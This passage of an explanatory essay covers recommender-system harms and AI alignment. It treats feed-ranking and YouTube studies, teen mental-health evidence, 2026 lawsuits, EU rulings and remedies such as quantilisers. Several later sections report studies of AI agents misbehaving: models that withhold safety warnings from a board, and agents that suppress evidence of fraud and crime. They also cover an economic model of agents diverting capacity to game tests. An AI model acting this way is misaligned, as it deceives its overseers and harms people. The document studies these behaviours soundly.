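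Randomised experiments have tested the effects of feed ranking directly. For three months around the 2020 US election, Meta gave some consenting users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

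People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both services. They saw more political posts, more posts from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. Neither their political attitudes nor their dislike of the other party changed detectably. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no detectable effect on polarisation.

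Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) did find an effect, in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts in their feeds that expressed hatred of the other party or hostility to democratic norms, such as support for political violence. It moved those posts down the feed for some users and up for others, without X's cooperation.

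The experiment lasted ten days. Compared with people whose feeds were left alone, those who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about two points colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the usual drift in American opinion.

Sample size doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. If ratings of the other party vary by about 25 points from person to person, comparing two halves of a sample of 23,000 gives a standard error of about a third of a point, so a two-point change would have been easy to detect. Both studies took place during a campaign, so the campaign setting doesn't explain the difference either.

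A likelier reason is that the studies changed different things. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts but adds political posts from dubious sources, and these effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they suspected of doing harm.

The experiment may also have compared a chronological feed with something better than Facebook's normal ranking. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta introduced emergency measures around the election in late 2020, and that these reduced the share of news from untrustworthy sources in the ranked feed.

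An algorithm's effects can also persist after people stop using it. *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on several issues, such as the investigations into Donald Trump, but those who switched the other way did not move back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after leaving it. An experiment that only turns ranking off, as Meta's did, would miss an effect like this.

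Even so, X's ranking did not significantly change how much people disliked the other party. Piccardi and colleagues show that a feed can change this, at least for a few days among people who use X in a browser, but they didn't measure how much of the existing dislike X's own formula had caused. There is now good evidence that ranking can affect political attitudes, but the evidence that it has greatly damaged public debate is still weak.

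### YouTube and the far right

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2018) made the best-known case against YouTube in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*. After she watched videos of Trump rallies, the site began to recommend white supremacist rants. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She suspected that the algorithm recommended increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching for longer.

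*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) tracked who commented on which channels over several years and found that many people commenting on far-right videos had earlier commented only on milder ones. This does not show that YouTube's recommendations caused the shift, because friends, events and other websites also move people towards extreme views, and the researchers could not see the recommendations each person had received.

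Browsing records do not fit Tufekci's account well. *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021) used data on more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. It found that far-right videos had a small, committed audience that often arrived from elsewhere on the web, and that people did not tend to watch more extreme videos as a session went on. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) followed 1,181 people in 2020 and found that most viewing of extremist channels came from people who already scored high on racial or gender resentment. These viewers mainly reached the videos through subscriptions and outside links.

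In a later experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had automated accounts copy the viewing histories of real people. Some accounts then continued to copy the person, while others followed only YouTube's recommendations. Following the recommendations led on average to less partisan viewing, especially for accounts that had copied heavy consumers of partisan videos. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) slanted the recommendations on a video site they built to resemble YouTube and found little effect on the opinions of nearly 9,000 people, though each person used the site only briefly.

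YouTube said in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, so studies of later years may describe a problem it had already partly fixed. The first set of browsing records mostly predates the change, which weakens this objection. In one dissenting study, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts and found that problematic channels made up a growing share of YouTube's recommendations to some of them, particularly those with right-wing histories, though the increase was modest.

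All these studies could miss a rare effect. If recommendations radicalised one viewer in 100,000, a panel of 300,000 would contain about three such people, too few to show up in an average. Among two billion users, there would be 20,000. The studies are fairly strong evidence that YouTube didn't routinely draw ordinary viewers towards extremism, but they can't rule out rare cases.

### Teenagers' mental health

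Facebook opened to one college after another, starting with Harvard in February 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared students at colleges that got it early with students at colleges that got it later. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, partly, it seems, because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

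The study of Facebook's roll-out is probably the best causal evidence that a social network harmed young people's mental health, but it is poor evidence about engagement ranking. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, when most of the roll-out was over. In 2004, students had no feed and browsed from profile to profile themselves.

Critics argue that the link between technology use and adolescent well-being is too small to matter. *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 British and American adolescents. Technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. In one of the surveys, eating potatoes had a similar association with well-being. Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt reply that these figures mix social media with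 television and other screens, and that the correlation is clearly larger for social media use among girls.

A small average effect can still matter. If mental health follows a bell curve and 10% of students fall below some threshold for poor mental health, a shift of 0.085 standard deviations towards worse health raises that to 11.6%, or 16 more students in every thousand. Correlations could also miss some harm. If everyone's friends stay at home with their phones, a girl who hardly uses hers is lonely too, so comparing her with heavy users won't show the harm, though comparing whole colleges will. On the other hand, unhappy teenagers may simply use their phones more, which would make the correlations overstate the harm.

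Meta's own research has featured heavily in the argument. A 2019 slide stated that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. After the *Wall Street Journal* published it in 2021, the company said that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues. It also said that on 11 other problems, including loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who were struggling said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Both versions rely on what girls believed was causing their feelings.

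Two later disclosures are more informative. In court filings that became public in November 2025, plaintiffs described a Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and said its method was flawed because participants' expectations could have affected their answers. The objection is fair, but it applies to nearly every study that asks people to give up social media, including the four-week Facebook break described earlier.

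The other study bears directly on ranking. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Meta had surveyed 1,149 teenagers and looked at their Instagram feeds. Among the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of what they saw concerned body judgment, eating disorders and similar subjects, compared with 3.3% for the others. Meta's researchers noted that they could not tell which came first. The posts may have made these teenagers unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have lingered on such posts and the recommender supplied more. Even then, the recommender might be making things worse.

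There is reasonable evidence that social media slightly harms young people's mental health on average, and probably harms some of them much more. Little is known about how much of this harm comes from ranking.

### The trials of 2026

American courts have had to decide without waiting for better data. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of thousands of cases brought by young people and their families. The plaintiff, 20-year-old Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury, which was not unanimous, awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%.

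Section 230, a US law, protects companies from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content Kaley had seen. They considered features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Her lawyers had to show only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said she had averaged one minute a day on its endless feed of short videos.

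A Los Angeles judge has since refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and YouTube appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

On 24 March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks of sexual exploitation and of harm to young users' mental health, and ordered it to pay $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury in the same case, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category more often used for things like pollution. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million and, among other measures, to limit teenagers' monthly use and restrict notifications (KANW, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico*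 (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that he compared the harm to factory pollution that spreads beyond the site, which is in effect an externality.

Biedscheid accepted that Meta had created addictive algorithms, but said he could not order it to change them, or to remove infinite scroll or autoplay. He cited Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said it would appeal against both decisions. In October, another New Mexico judge imposed a much larger penalty of $25 billion, but it was for misleading statements about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, so it adds little evidence about addictive design (Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026)).

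Most of the other cases have ended in settlements. In August Meta agreed to pay nearly every US state a total of up to $18 billion and to change how its apps work for teenagers. A second Los Angeles trial ended in early November, when Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled with two teenagers shortly after jury selection began (CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). YouTube has agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion, but a majority of them must still approve the deal (The Straits Times' *YouTube finalising multibillion-dollar settlement with US schools over social media addiction claims*). The next federal trial, over schools in Tucson, Arizona, is due in February 2027, with Meta, TikTok and Snap as defendants (The News International's *YouTube nears $3B deal with US school districts over addiction claims, report*).

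These settlements and verdicts are weaker evidence of harm than the sums suggest. A company may settle to avoid an expensive and embarrassing trial. The Los Angeles jury decided what had contributed to one woman's illness, which is little evidence about teenagers in general, and the first New Mexico verdict was about what Meta had told people. The internal documents that the trials made public have been more useful, and the suits over ChatGPT may eventually bring out similar ones.

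### What the European Commission wants changed

European regulators have come closer to challenging the objective itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can therefore find a breach without proving that anyone became ill.

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found against TikTok over infinite scroll and other features that it said could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Instagram and Facebook on 10 July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists possible remedies,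 such as turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the recommender "less engagement-oriented". The Commission also criticises Meta for disregarding information about how long minors use its apps at night.

Meta disagreed and said the Commission had ignored its accounts for teenagers, which let parents cap use at 15 minutes a day (Engadget's *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*). *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, calls the legal basis for the July finding contestable and the announcement partly symbolic.

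On 6 November the Commission said that TikTok's recommender shows more videos about sadness or body image to people who watch them, which may harm vulnerable people (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). TikTok has a "not interested" button, but its algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. The Commission suggests that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and rely more on what users explicitly ask for, according to Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*.

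The difference matters for a girl with an eating disorder who presses the button on every diet video but can't help watching each one first, much as the party guest in Kleinberg and colleagues' example can't help eating the crisps. All three findings are preliminary, and a final decision could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover.

### Was it the platform or its objective?

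Suppose men on the razor company's dating app become depressed more often than other men. The company could close the app in some towns to see whether it causes the depression. It could keep the app open but list people in the order they joined, to see whether ranking makes the depression worse. To see whether the objective causes the harm, it would have to keep ranking people and change only what the ranking optimises, perhaps from razor sales to matches that both people are still glad of a month later.

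Braghieri and colleagues made the first kind of comparison, and the 2020 election experiment was an example of the second. Piccardi and colleagues came closest to the third, but their software demoted one type of post without otherwise changing X's objective. Nobody made any of these comparisons in Myanmar.

The features in the Los Angeles trial are hard to classify. Infinite scroll keeps people on an app whatever its ranking formula rewards, so changing the formula would not remove the harm. But if managers try many designs and keep those that raise time spent, they are optimising the app's features for engagement.

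*Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that in 2017 Facebook's ranking formula began giving an angry-face reaction five times the weight of a like. By 2019 the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they used Facebook as much as before. Merrill and Oremus don't report whether users became less angry.

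## If sales rise, whose goal has been missed?

Facebook's managers decided to count an angry reaction as five likes, and the razor company's directors decided to reward their AI for sales. A sceptic could say that the software did what it was built to do in both cases. The razor company chose to link its dating app to its sales records and to reward the AI for years of blade purchases. If the directors then see what the app does to their customers and keep the profits, calling this an AI problem treats their decision as a malfunction. It also suggests the wrong remedy, because an AI that matched its owners' aims more closely might be better at keeping men single.

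The objection applies to the whole field of AI *alignment*, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether the field was only ever meant to make AI serve the companies that control it.

If the directors know how the system raises sales and don't mind, the sceptic is right that their goal hasn't been missed. But the sceptic assumes that sales were all the company wanted, and that only the company's wishes count.

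### Four parties and three behaviours

| | Owner | Customer | Third parties | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding single men | Wants more sales from the same budget, and gets them | Wants useful adverts, and a single man probably sees more of them | Rival sellers want to keep their sales, and lose some | Generally accepts this kind of competition |
| Giving them better terms | Wants the extra sales, but not a row with married customers | Wants a low price, which only the single man gets | A married man's family wants lower bills, and doesn't get them | Disagrees about whether this is fair |
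| Making more men single | Gets more sales, but may find the method appalling | Wants a partner, and doesn't find one | The people he would have met miss a partner too | Generally objects, especially if the company hides it |

The last row differs from the others in both the size of the harm and who suffers it. In the earlier example, a man who stays single spends $20 more a year on blades. If he would have paid even $500 for a year with a partner, he loses $25 for every extra dollar the company takes. The directors would drop the scheme if they had to compensate him, but they can raise sales without doing so.

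### Can the owner lose as well?

An AI told to pursue profit may also withhold information its owners would want. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, So (2026) had eight language models review documents from a fictional consumer goods manufacturer. Each document contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below the level that regulators record.

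In some trials, the models also read that their primary objective was to maximise profitability, and that they should neither raise false alarms nor miss real risks. With these instructions, the share of reviews that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, and the share that simply accepted the expert's reassurance rose by 6.8 percentage points.

The study used warnings that a competent reviewer might or might not have passed to the board, so a model that did not alert the board was not necessarily wrong. Three of the eight models hardly changed their judgments. In a follow-up with four models, telling them to use sound business judgment had much the same effect as telling them to maximise profit, while an objective concerned only with safety had almost none. Still, if a warning that a model did not pass on turned out to be serious, the owners would pay for an accident that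 their board could have prevented.

Other experiments show AI agents protecting a company at other people's expense. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers gave 16 models the task of maximising a company's profit. In most cases, the agents chose to suppress evidence of fraud and violent crime.

### Direct and social alignment

Korinek and Balwit use two tests to separate these problems in *Aligned with Whom?* (2022). A system has *direct alignment* if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It has *social alignment* if its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The tests differ in whether they count externalities, such as the harm to people a man on the dating app never meets.

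Direct alignment can fail at three points. The operator may not have worked out what she wants, she may not convey it properly, or the system may carry it out badly. The razor company's directors might never have considered their customers' love lives, might have considered them but written only "increase sales", or might have trained an AI that learned to pursue single men instead of sales.

Korinek and Balwit describe a developer called Mark, whose recommender increases engagement on a social network but also increases political polarisation. If Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the same software with the same effects has done what he wanted, and social alignment has failed.

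The dating app therefore fails both the direct and the social test if the razor company's directors are horrified by it, but only the social test if they are content. In the second case, the sceptic has found an example that passes the direct test, but the men on the app are no better off. Real companies can be harder to classify because the "operator" is often several people who disagree, as Zuckerberg and his staff did over Facebook's ranking.

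A system can be socially aligned even if some people lose from it. A company that takes customers from a rival by selling a better razor hurts that rival, but most societies have decided to allow this. On many other questions people disagree, and no voting rule reliably turns their views into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore count a system as socially misaligned only when it goes against a choice that people generally agree on. By this standard, a system that secretly keeps men single is misaligned, but one that advertises to them is not. The bachelor discount can't be classified until people agree on whether it is fair, which is unsatisfying for anyone who has to decide now whether to offer it.

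### Is the profit motive the real problem?

Some critics think alignment research has concentrated on the first test because companies pay for it. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Its main example is the standard method of training a chatbot on people's choices between pairs of answers, which it compares to a marketing focus group. The method produces a chatbot that people like and will pay for, but according to the essay it probably does little to prevent long-term harm. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that many supposed accidents are by-products of basic design choices.

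In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition, profit and speed conflict with safety, and that people cannot expect AI to share their values if the economy that produces it does not. Their proposals include replacing optimisation with *satisficing*, which means stopping at a result that is good enough.

Meta's comparison of possible fines with its revenue from scam adverts supports these critics. But the central banks whose monetary targets failed in the 1970s had no shareholders to please, and neither do most schools that teach to the test. A state-owned razor company with a sales target would face the same problem. Commercial and intended goals also overlap a good deal, since a chatbot that understands what its user meant is both better aligned and easier to sell.

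The critics' argument is stronger when a harm is profitable, because a company then has little reason to pay anyone to look for it. El and Zou note that the harm from deceptive marketing usually falls on the public, and that the company may face consequences only if a court finds it liable. Researchers have studied such incentives less than technical methods, according to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). In that paper's model, the kind of competition between firms strongly affects how much they invest in safety.

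### How quickly do customers find out?

Customers can sometimes give a company the missing incentive to prevent harm by leaving. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The dating app's harm is all three, whereas a bad blade cuts the man who bought it, usually within a few shaves, and he knows which company is responsible.

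Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues built a model around this difference in timing in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025). They call a product *glossy* if features such as attractive packaging or costs that only appear later make it look better than it is for a while. As their working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), details, a platform offers a customer one product at a time and charges what he currently believes it is worth. A bad product eventually disappoints him, but not while its gloss lasts, and a good one never does. Each day without bad news therefore makes him more confident that the product is good and willing to pay more.

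At first, neither the platform nor the customer can tell which products are glossy. The platform then learns this from data on similar customers, but the customer doesn't realise it has. The platform can use this knowledge to steer him away from bad products or towards them.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows when it will do each. A man pays 50 cents a week for blades, which are worth $1 a week to him if they are good and nothing if they are bad. The company promotes one of two razors to him for a year. The plain razor has a 60% chance of being good, and if it is bad, he finds out after a week and stops buying. The glossy razor is certainly bad, but he finds out only when the gloss wears off. A company that can't tell the razors apart picks one at random.

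| Average result over a year | Gloss lasts 1 week | Gloss lasts 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue if it can't tell | $8.15 | $17.90 |
| Company's revenue if it can tell | $15.80 | $20.00 |
| Customer's net gain if it can't tell | $7.45 | −$2.30 |
| Customer's net gain if it can tell | $15.40 | −$20.00 |

In both columns, the company earns more when it has the information. If the gloss is short-lived, the company promotes the plain razor and the customer's gain roughly doubles, but if the gloss is long-lived, it promotes the bad razor and the customer loses heavily. The company switches razors when the gloss lasts about 32 weeks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that the platform always profits from its information, while customers gain if gloss fades fast enough and lose if it fades slowly enough.

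They also show that a wider choice of products can make things worse when gloss is long-lived, because the platform has more glossy products to pick from. If each product independently has a 20% chance of being glossy, the chance that at least one is glossy is 67% with five products and 99% with twenty.

The razor company's blades belong in the first column, so its data on customers would probably help them find good blades. Other parts of the business may not belong there, because a cheap handle that takes expensive blades, or a subscription that is hard to cancel, can look like a bargain for months.

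A social media user notices a dull post in a second, but may take years to notice what an hour of scrolling a day has displaced. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people partly underestimate their own self-control problems. A 2024 draft by Acemoglu and colleagues gives catchy early content on social media as an example of gloss, along with mobile games such as Candy Crush, which let players succeed early and sell them extras later. On the razor company's dating app, the gloss might never wear off, because a man can't compare his matches with the ones he didn't get.

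If customers knew that the platform could recognise glossy products, they could treat any surprising offer as a warning, and the manipulation would stop working. The model also includes only one platform. Acemoglu and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure how common such manipulation is.

Competition could help customers even if no seller shares their goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) considers a user who consults several AI models, each with a different bias. It finds conditions under which he can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model, provided that some weighted average of the providers' goals is close to his own. Suppose a man cares equally about a close shave and a low price. Two shopping assistants, one optimised only for closeness and the other only for price, could together serve him well. But if every assistant earns a commission on blades,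 no average of their goals removes the bias towards selling him too many. Dating apps that all profit from users who keep searching would have the same problem.

Competition can also penalise careful developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer who delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

### Can prices restrain a misaligned agent?

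In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether markets can restrain an AI agent that wastes its owner's resources. In the model, every company gives an AI agent some computing capacity, *A*. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, and uses the rest for production. The owner knows that the agent values test scores but can't control how it uses the capacity.

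The agent chooses *b* to maximise *m*Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*). Here Π is the company's profit, *m* is the share of it that people can expect to keep, and *f* is the value of the test score, which rises more slowly with each extra unit diverted. An agent that puts little weight on scores may divert nothing, because the first unit would lower *m*Π by more than it raised *f*.

Prices limit how much capacity the other agents divert. If they all divert more, companies produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful computing more profitable at the margin, which gives each agent a reason to shift capacity back to useful work. This happens only because each agent values profit as well as its score.

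Shared risk weakens the restraint. In the model, diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, for instance because one company's agent damages systems that others rely on. The loss would reduce profits but not test scores. As it becomes more likely, *m* falls, useful work becomes less attractive and agents divert more. The same economy can then settle into very different states, depending on what agents expect the others to do. In one of Pinter's illustrations, where a loss destroys 99% of output, agents may divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%. The chance of a loss is about 14% in the first state and 99% in the second.

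To get more realistic numbers, Pinter asked four AI models three times each for estimates. Their central estimates imply that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity and that the yearly chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. Shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion, and there is no second, worse state.

This is mild reassurance at best. The low diversion in effect came from the models' own estimates of how much agents would divert if there were no shared risk. Some of the models' more pessimistic scenarios gave very different results, including two in which the chance of a loss was about 68% and 83%. The exercise is better evidence of how the parts of the model fit together than of how much real agents divert.

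Price discipline would also not help the men on the dating app, because prices discourage an agent from wasting the company's money but not from making money at someone else's expense. An AI that keeps the men single raises profit, so in this model its work counts as useful.

### Engineering, incentives or both

Advertising razors to single men needs no correction if it only saves the company from wasting adverts. In the other cases, a useful test is whether the people in charge would pay for a correction once they had seen the evidence.

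A company would usually want to fix an AI that had learned to target single men while sales fell, or a coding agent that had cheated on a faulty test. The owner loses from such mistakes, so better engineering should help. It also helped with the software that used cost to measure patients' need for care, although a health system that mainly wanted to cut its spending might have been less interested in the fix.

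Better engineering won't help when the directors know what the dating app does and like the results. They need a reason to stop, and an occasional small fine would not be enough. If the company gains $20 a year from each man it keeps single, and only one case in fifty is detected, the penalty for each detected case has to exceed $1,000 per year before the scheme loses money. Scam adverts on Meta's platforms are mostly this kind of problem, since the company could already detect likely fraud and chose to block only the near-certain cases.

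The science careers advert needed both better software and outside pressure to build it. Women could miss the advert without anyone intending that, so better software could help. But Meta built such software for housing adverts only under a legal settlement.

The dating app also needs both if its directors don't know what is happening but would be horrified by it. To find out, they would have to pay for an experiment that would most likely lead to lower razor sales. Owners in Pinter's model have a similarly weak incentive to pay for checks that make cheating less attractive to their agents. People would be better off if all companies moved a little money from computing capacity to such checks, but no company has enough reason to do so alone, because most of the reduction in shared risk would benefit the others.

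## What keeps a proxy close to its goal, and how well does it work?

Suppose the razor company's directors are horrified by what their dating app does and will pay for a remedy. They could give the AI a better measure to raise, make it optimise less aggressively, take away some of its tools, or check its effects and correct it as they go. If directors would rather keep the profits, legislators can force some of these changes on them.

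### Surveys and return visits

The obvious signal to add to sales is customer feedback. Social platforms collect it with *item-level surveys*, which ask a small random sample of users about a single post, such as whether it was worth their time. The platform then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and gives the prediction a weight in the ranking formula. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% over a 15-day test.

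The predictions of users' answers are weak, though. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. At that level, a post with a predicted rating two standard deviations above average can be expected to get an actual rating only 0.4 standard deviations above average. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Several platforms got quite different answers when they asked whether a post made the reader angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

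Another candidate is *retention*, whether people are still using a service months later. YouTube once ranked tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality checks, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A company that judged either test by its first few weeks would have chosen the ranking that led to less use in the long run.

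Retention still counts people who return out of habit, and on dating apps and job sites it falls when the product works, because people who find a partner or a job leave. In *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations*, Griffith describes building a job recommender about twelve years earlier that worked well, which he credits to the employers who paid for the site wanting good matches as much as the job seekers did. On a dating app, by contrast, users pay for as long as they keep searching. Griffith's account is one engineer's recollection and gives no figures on how many people found work. Even on the job site, the free recommendations drew so many people away from the paid search page that they cost the company thousands of dollars a day.

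### Jobs people want and can get

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) compares several proxies in two field experiments with the French public employment service. In the paper's model, the value of seeing a vacancy depends on how much the job seeker would gain from the job and how likely he is to get it. If *a* is the chance that he applies and *p* is the chance that he gets the job if he does, the value is proportional to *p* × −ln(1 − *a*). The chance of applying is informative because people apply only when a job seems worth the effort. When *a* is small, the formula is close to *p* × *a*, the chance that he both applies and gets the job.

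The vacancies in this table are invented.

| Vacancy | Chance he applies (*a*) | Chance he gets it if he applies (*p*) | Value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular job | 10% | 5% | 5.3 |
| Decent job | 5% | 20% | 10.3 |
| Easy job to get | 1% | 40% | 4.0 |

Ranking the jobs by applications puts the popular one first, and ranking them by the chance of success puts the easy one first, although the decent job is worth about twice as much as either.

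In the first experiment, in March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each saw ten vacancies. Some saw a ranking based on their stated preferences, some saw one based on predicted hires, and the rest saw one of three mixtures of the two. The even mixture kept the half of the vacancies with the best hiring prospects, then sorted them by preference. People gave its vacancies the highest ratings and clicked on them about 15% more often than on those from the preference ranking.

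The second experiment, in June 2023, had 30,973 participants and added new rankings. One ordered vacancies by predicted applications. Another, the combined ranking, was based on predicted hires but also took account of preferences and predicted applications. Both drew about twice as many applications as the preference ranking, although people still applied to fewer than one in a hundred of the vacancies they saw.

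The combined ranking came close to the best possible one on the researchers' measure of welfare. The application ranking was only slightly behind, so one well-chosen proxy provided most of the benefit. Bied and colleagues warn that this may not hold where recommendations more strongly affect whether people apply.

The welfare measure comes from the model, and nobody asked people months later whether they were happy with their jobs. Counting hires would have been a more direct test, but the first experiment produced only three, and the second found at most a tentative increase for one mixture. The model also treats each job seeker separately, but when a real service sends everyone to the same good vacancy, each person is less likely to get it.

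The razor company could copy the method by multiplying the chance that a man buys a razor by the chance that he doesn't return it. This would expose a bad razor but not the dating app's effect, because men kept single by the app have no reason to return their razors.

### Pushing less hard

A *quantiliser* starts from a list of ordinary actions, such as campaigns of the kind the company's marketers already write. It ranks them by expected sales, keeps, say, the top tenth, and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed the idea in 2016. With a top-tenth cutoff, no campaign is more than ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from the whole list. If one campaign in 1,000 is disastrous, the quantiliser picks a disastrous one at most 1% of the time, however profitable it looks. An AI that always takes the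 top campaign might pick a disastrous one every time.

The earlier example shows the drawback. Suppose again that 5% of 10,000 campaigns are unethical, and that these look half a standard deviation more profitable on average than the ethical ones.

| How the AI chooses | Chance of an unethical campaign | Apparent profit (standard deviations above the ethical average) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 5% | 0.0 |
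| At random from the top tenth | 10% | 1.8 |
| The most profitable-looking campaign | 25% | 3.9 |

Whether the company really loses by settling for 1.8 depends on how the errors in its estimates are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, the top campaign is probably better. With the heavy-tailed errors described earlier, an advert that scored 3 was worth more than one that scored 10.

The limit applies to each choice separately, so a company that ran 1,000 campaigns a year would still expect about 100 unethical ones. The limit also helps little when harmful actions are common on the list. Many of the ranking formulas an engineer might try on the dating app would introduce men to slightly less suitable people, and these formulas could fill the top tenth by razor sales.

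The company could instead give the AI a target level of sales and stop counting gains beyond it. In the earlier example, a hundred offers to single men raised yearly sales by $600, and thirty break-ups raised them by another $600. If gains are capped at $600, the offers alone reach the cap and the break-ups add nothing to the AI's score. If the cap is $1,200, the break-ups raise the score again, because the company can't afford more offers. A cap therefore works only if acceptable methods can reach it.

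Uncertainty weakens the cap further. Suppose the offers bring in either $400 or $800, with equal probability. With a cap at $600, the average score is $500, and the AI can raise it to $600 by arranging ten break-ups in case the offers bring in only $400. The company can avoid this by asking for an *average* gain of $600, which the offers already provide, and penalising the AI if its plan's average is higher. Even then, thirty break-ups and no offers would meet the target equally well, so the company needs a second rule for choosing between plans, such as taking the one closest to what it did last year.

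No field experiment appears to have tested either design in a business, so the case for them rests mostly on this kind of arithmetic.

### Taking away tools and time

The surest way to fix the dating app is to separate it from the razor business by keeping razor sales out of its data and rewarding its software only for good matches. The AI can still find single men and send them offers. The company loses $20 a year for each man who finds a partner as a result, but it should never have tried to earn that money.

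Shortening the period over which sales are counted is a weaker version of the same remedy. If a poor match today sells extra blades six months from now, an AI scored on thirty days of sales gets no credit for them. But the YouTube and Facebook tests support a longer period, because the benefits of better content took months to appear.

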